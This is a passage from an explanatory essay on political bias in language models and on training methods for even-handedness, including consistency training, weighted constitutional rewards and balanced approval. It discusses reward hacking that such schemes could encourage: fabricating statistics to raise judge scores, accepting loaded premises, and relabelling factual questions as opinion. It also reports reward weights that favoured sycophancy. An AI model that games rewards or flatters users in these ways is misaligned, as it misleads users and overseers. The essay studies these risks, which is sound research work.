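Fulay and colleagues then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pairing a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap was usually wider in larger models. The lean varied by topic. The researchers' regression coefficients imply that the reward models favoured left-leaning statements on labour unions but right-leaning ones on the death penalty and, slightly, on taxes. The models showed almost no preference on the minimum wage.

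These scores don't show that the reward models got facts wrong, because the political statements had no answer key. They do suggest that training on nonpolitical facts can bring a political preference with it. There are several possible reasons for this:

- **Political content in the training sets.** Fulay and colleagues found such content in about 2% of the questions designed to elicit falsehoods and less than 1% of the other sets. They removed what they found before training, and the lean still appeared.
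- **Writing style.** False statements might contain "not" more often, for example, and so might right-leaning ones. A simple program that looked only at short sequences of words showed a similar lean when trained on the 4,000 simple statements, but no clear relationship to the lean on the other three sets.
- **The political statements themselves.** GPT-3.5 wrote them, and it may have written better versions of the left-leaning ones. Fulay and colleagues checked their quality but acknowledge that generated text can introduce bias.
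- **Real differences in accuracy.** Left-leaning statements about climate change may agree with the science more often. This is less convincing for labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values.
- **The text that Pythia learned from before this training.** Later research makes this explanation more plausible.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined samples of the text used to train three families of models, including Pythia. They classified 4.46% of the documents in Pythia's training text as left-leaning and 1.75% as right-leaning. Across eight policy issues, the positions common in the training text correlated strongly (0.88) with the models' positions. This figure is imprecise because it covers only eight issues, and a correlation can't show that the text caused the models' positions. But Pythia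 may already have associated left-leaning views with reliable writing before Fulay and colleagues trained it to prefer true statements.

Researchers could test this by training the same models on an unrelated preference, such as grammatical over ungrammatical sentences. If the same lean appeared, truthfulness wouldn't be the cause. They could also divide the political statements into empirical and normative ones. Greater accuracy couldn't explain a preference for left-leaning statements among the normative ones.

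### Rewards for equal treatment

Phan and colleagues try to remove political bias by rewarding models for treating the two sides alike. Their main concern is bias that is hard to notice in a single reply. For example, GPT-5.5 listed harms at length when they asked it to criticise Christianity, but when they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and gave a more guarded answer.

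Phan and colleagues' method, political consistency training, starts with a Wikipedia list of about 1,000 controversial subjects. They used a language model to select around 500 with a clear left–right divide in American or Western politics, then made two kinds of training prompts from these, 500 of each.

The first kind is about how good or bad a particular left- or right-wing position is. Another model scores each reply from 0 to 5 for helpfulness, giving low scores to refusals and heavy hedging. The aim is to make the trained model argue equally readily for or against either side.

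The second kind just asks the model to "tell me about" a subject. For each subject, Gemini 3.1 Pro had already written two reference answers, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. A judge places the trained model's answer on a scale between them and also scores how much substance it has. The reward is the product of the two scores:

| | Little substance | Some substance, empty conclusion | Substance and a real conclusion |
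| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As slanted as a reference answer | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Somewhat slanted | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Midway between them | 0 | 4 | 12 |

Multiplying the scores stops the model from earning a high reward just by avoiding the subject. A substantive answer with some slant earns 6, more than the 4 earned by a balanced answer that concludes only that the debate continues.

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way and tested it on new prompts. The first three rows below come from Anthropic's test of whether a model helps equally with opposing requests. The other two come from the researchers' own test, which uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan.

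| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even-handedness | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals | 4% | 0% |
| Replies that add opposing views | 39% | 43% |
| Helpfulness | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Similar tone and framing for both sides | 20.9% | 61.5% |

The trained model scored higher on even-handedness than every leading model the researchers tested, but this doesn't show that it was nearly free of bias. Its score for tone and framing was much lower, at 61.5%, though still higher than any other model's. The even-handedness result also depends on the judge. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that judges may apply the even-handedness test differently. As a judge, Claude put more weight on whether both replies had arguments of similar depth and quality.

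For the same reason, scores may not be comparable between studies. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok 4 scored 96% when Anthropic ran the test in November 2025, while the later Grok 4.3 scored 53% in Phan and colleagues' version. The model may have changed, or the judges may have applied the test differently.

### Even-handed errors

Phan and colleagues did not measure factual accuracy. A model can treat both sides equally and be wrong about both. Suppose one user asks a model to argue for a higher minimum wage, and it cites an invented study in which hiring rose by 8%. Another user asks it to argue against the increase, and it cites an invented study in which hiring fell by 8%. The pair could receive the top score for even-handedness because both replies are specific and persuasive.

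The training may encourage such inventions. To score at least 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, a reply must include specific evidence such as dates, statistics or court cases. The reward is −0.5 for a score of 3 and +1 for a score of 4, so a made-up statistic could turn a penalty into a reward. The instructions for the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, don't include checking the evidence. The model might detect an obvious falsehood anyway, but the scoring rules don't penalize one.

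Some training prompts may also discourage accurate answers. One of the researchers' examples asks how bad aggressive climate policies are for the economy. If the effect varies from policy to policy, an accurate reply should question the premise. But the judge gives low scores to replies that argue against what the user requested or present both sides instead, and low scores earn negative rewards. The model could learn to accept loaded premises from both sides equally.

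Rewarding the midpoint is similarly risky because the most accurate account may be closer to one of the two reference answers. Phan and colleagues limited this problem by telling Gemini not to make incorrect claims in either answer, so the answers should differ mainly in emphasis and wording. They also list false balance as a form of manipulation and argue that their method does not change settled conclusions. This claim is plausible, but testing it would require questions with known answers.

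Instructions alone worked less well than training. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the instructions from Anthropic's website, its score for similar tone and framing rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

### Adjustable rewards from a constitution

A single reward score combines many qualities, so developers can't easily change one without affecting the others. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, separated them. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 specific criteria, including accuracy, overstated certainty, arguments for liberal positions and arguments for conservative ones. They used 89 of these in their experiments. The reward for a reply $y$ is a weighted sum of its scores:

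$$R(y) = \sum_k w_k \, s_k(y)$$

Here $s_k$ is the reply's score on criterion $k$, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. Gaebler and colleagues first chose weights that reproduced a language model's rankings of replies. They then changed some of the weights, picked the highest-scoring reply to each prompt, and trained three open models to imitate those replies.

Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering it on liberal ones moved all three models to the right, including on political subjects left out of training. The weights can also reveal accidental incentives. For Gemma 3 12B, the initial weights rewarded sycophancy, which Anthropic's constitution discourages. When the researchers penalised sycophancy instead, the model's ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user had said they liked it.

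Accuracy and political argument have separate weights here, which comes closer to separating facts from values than a single balance score does. But changing the weight on one can still affect the other. Suppose a user asks how a minimum wage affects jobs, and the model writes two candidate replies. The scores below are invented.

| | Accuracy | Conservative argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reply with the correct job loss | 1.0 | 0.2 |
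| Reply with an exaggerated job loss | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If accuracy has a weight of 1 and conservative argument has a weight of 0.3, the correct reply scores higher than the exaggerated one, 1.06 to 0.87. If the developer raises the weight on conservative argument to 0.8, the exaggerated reply scores higher, 1.32 to 1.16, so training favours a wrong figure even though the weight on accuracy has not changed. Raising the weight on liberal argument could equally favour a reply that wrongly denied any job losses.

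The scores also have to be right. In these experiments, each model scored its own candidate replies. If a model would wrongly answer that a policy had no effect, it may also give that answer a high score for accuracy.

Gaebler and colleagues checked the trained models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Scores stayed broadly stable as the weights changed, although some trained models did worse than the originals. This suggests that the training largely preserved general knowledge, but most of MMLU has little to do with current politics, so the models could still make new errors on contested questions.

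### Approval from both sides

Neutrality could also depend on how much people on each side approve of an answer. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) first rule out any answer if another has more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. Of the remaining answers, they choose the one with the smallest difference in approval between the two sides.

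They tested this on 20 American political issues, including abortion, gun control and a federal minimum wage of $15. The prompts came from Reddit and ranged from neutral to strongly worded. In total, 7,434 people rated answers without knowing which model had written each one. The table shows average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four kinds of answer from GPT-5.4.

| | Conservative side | Liberal side |
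| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Conservative argument only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal argument only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The two-paragraph answer came closest to the researchers' definition of neutrality on 60% of the issues. Each side's average approval was only 0.06 lower for this answer than for one that argued for that side's position. Ordinary answers to strongly worded prompts got lower approval than ordinary answers to neutral prompts, but that doesn't mean the lower-rated answers contained more errors.

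The definition suits normative questions because they have no correct answer that approval could conflict with. On empirical questions, it can select a worse answer. In a hypothetical example with invented ratings, a user asks whether childhood vaccines cause autism, and people who trust vaccines and people who distrust them rate two answers.

| | People who trust vaccines | People who distrust vaccines | Difference |
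| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "No, large studies have found no link" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| "The evidence is divided" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The true answer is more popular with one group and the false answer with the other, so the first step rules out neither. The second step then picks the false answer because both groups approve of it equally, even though the true answer has higher average approval.

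Stray and colleagues acknowledge that "approval is not synonymous with truth" and limit their study to disputes about values. They ask about support for a carbon tax, for example, not about whether the climate is changing. They also suspect that their standard would encourage accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. Opponents probably will catch some errors, but a false claim that both sides believe, or that flatters both, would still meet the standard.

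Asking raters about accuracy might not help either. Participants also rated whether each answer was fair and unbiased, and these ratings were closely correlated with their approval. Stray and colleagues point out that research on news finds the same for perceived accuracy, so people may largely judge an article accurate if they like it.

The study covered only disputes about values, but the answers still contained factual claims. One participant liked Gemini's answer on the minimum wage because they learned from it that a higher minimum "can hurt people as well". That is partly an empirical claim, and a high approval rating doesn't show whether the answer got the size of the effect right.

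### Splitting a mixed question

Models could handle the factual and normative parts of a question separately. That requires separate labels, because people's factual answers are a poor substitute for their normative ones. *Judging Facts, Judging Norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) showed this with rules such as a ban on aggressive dogs. Some people labelled only whether the dog in a photo looked aggressive, while others read the rule and judged whether the dog broke it. The factual labels implied more violations than the direct judgments, and models trained on the factual labels predicted more violations than people found when they applied the rule.

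Raters who help train chatbots are usually asked which of two replies is better, which mixes judgements of fact with judgements of value. A rater may prefer a reply because it is more accurate or because they share its politics, and their choice doesn't show which. Developers could instead have specialists check the facts and have people from each side rate how fairly the reply describes the values at stake. Balagopalan and colleagues did not test this approach on chatbots or political questions.

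Consider the question "Did raising the minimum wage to $12 hurt poor workers?" It has at least four parts.

| Part of the question | Kind | How to grade the reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many low-paid jobs disappeared? | Empirical | Compare with the best estimates and their range |
| How much did pay change for those who kept their jobs? | Empirical | Compare with pay records |
| Is a group worse off if most members gain a little and a few lose a lot? | Normative | Check that both sides recognise their view |
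| Should the state have raised the wage? | Normative | Check that both sides recognise their view |

Suppose 1,000 people work 30 hours a week at $10 an hour, so each earns $300. The new minimum raises their hourly pay by 20%. Dube and Zipperer's median estimate of −0.13 implies that employment falls by about 2.6%, so about 26 people lose $300 a week and the other 974 gain $60. The group's total weekly pay rises from $300,000 to about $350,600.

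A model should give these figures to every user, whatever their politics. It could then explain that people who care most about total income would probably call this a gain for poor workers, while people who care most about those who end up worst off might call it a harm. Balanced approval would be a reasonable standard for that explanation, but it shouldn't affect the figures.

Some of the disagreement is also empirical, and the model should say so rather than call the whole question a matter of opinion. If the estimate were −1 instead, about 200 people would lose their jobs and total pay would fall to $288,000. Someone who cares only about total income would then change their mind about the policy without changing their values.

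A good objection is that choosing which facts to report is itself a value judgement. A reply that covers jobs and pay but leaves out prices may favour one side even if every figure is right. Stray and colleagues add that people with different values trust different sources and methods. Splitting the question makes these disagreements easier to find, though it can't remove them. Each side could name the outcomes it wants included before the model answers, and graders could still check every figure.

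If a developer penalises errors only in the parts of an answer that the model labels empirical, the model may learn to label difficult factual questions as matters of opinion. Graders would therefore also need to check the labels, using some politically sensitive questions that have clear factual answers.

Splitting political questions in this way is still a proposal. Among simpler remedies, clearer task instructions and curated evidence have raised scores against an answer key, but prompts asking for objectivity haven't reliably made verdicts less sensitive to loaded wording. Published results for consistency training and balanced approval don't include factual accuracy, and those for adjustable rewards include it only for general knowledge.

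Testing consistency training on factual questions would be fairly easy. Researchers could ask Qwen3-14B the contested economics questions from Lee and colleagues before and after the training. The smaller Qwen3-8B did much better on the pro-government findings than on the pro-market ones. If the training narrowed a similar gap by raising the lower score, the model would have become more accurate as well as more even-handed. If it only reduced the higher score, the model would look fairer but give more wrong answers.
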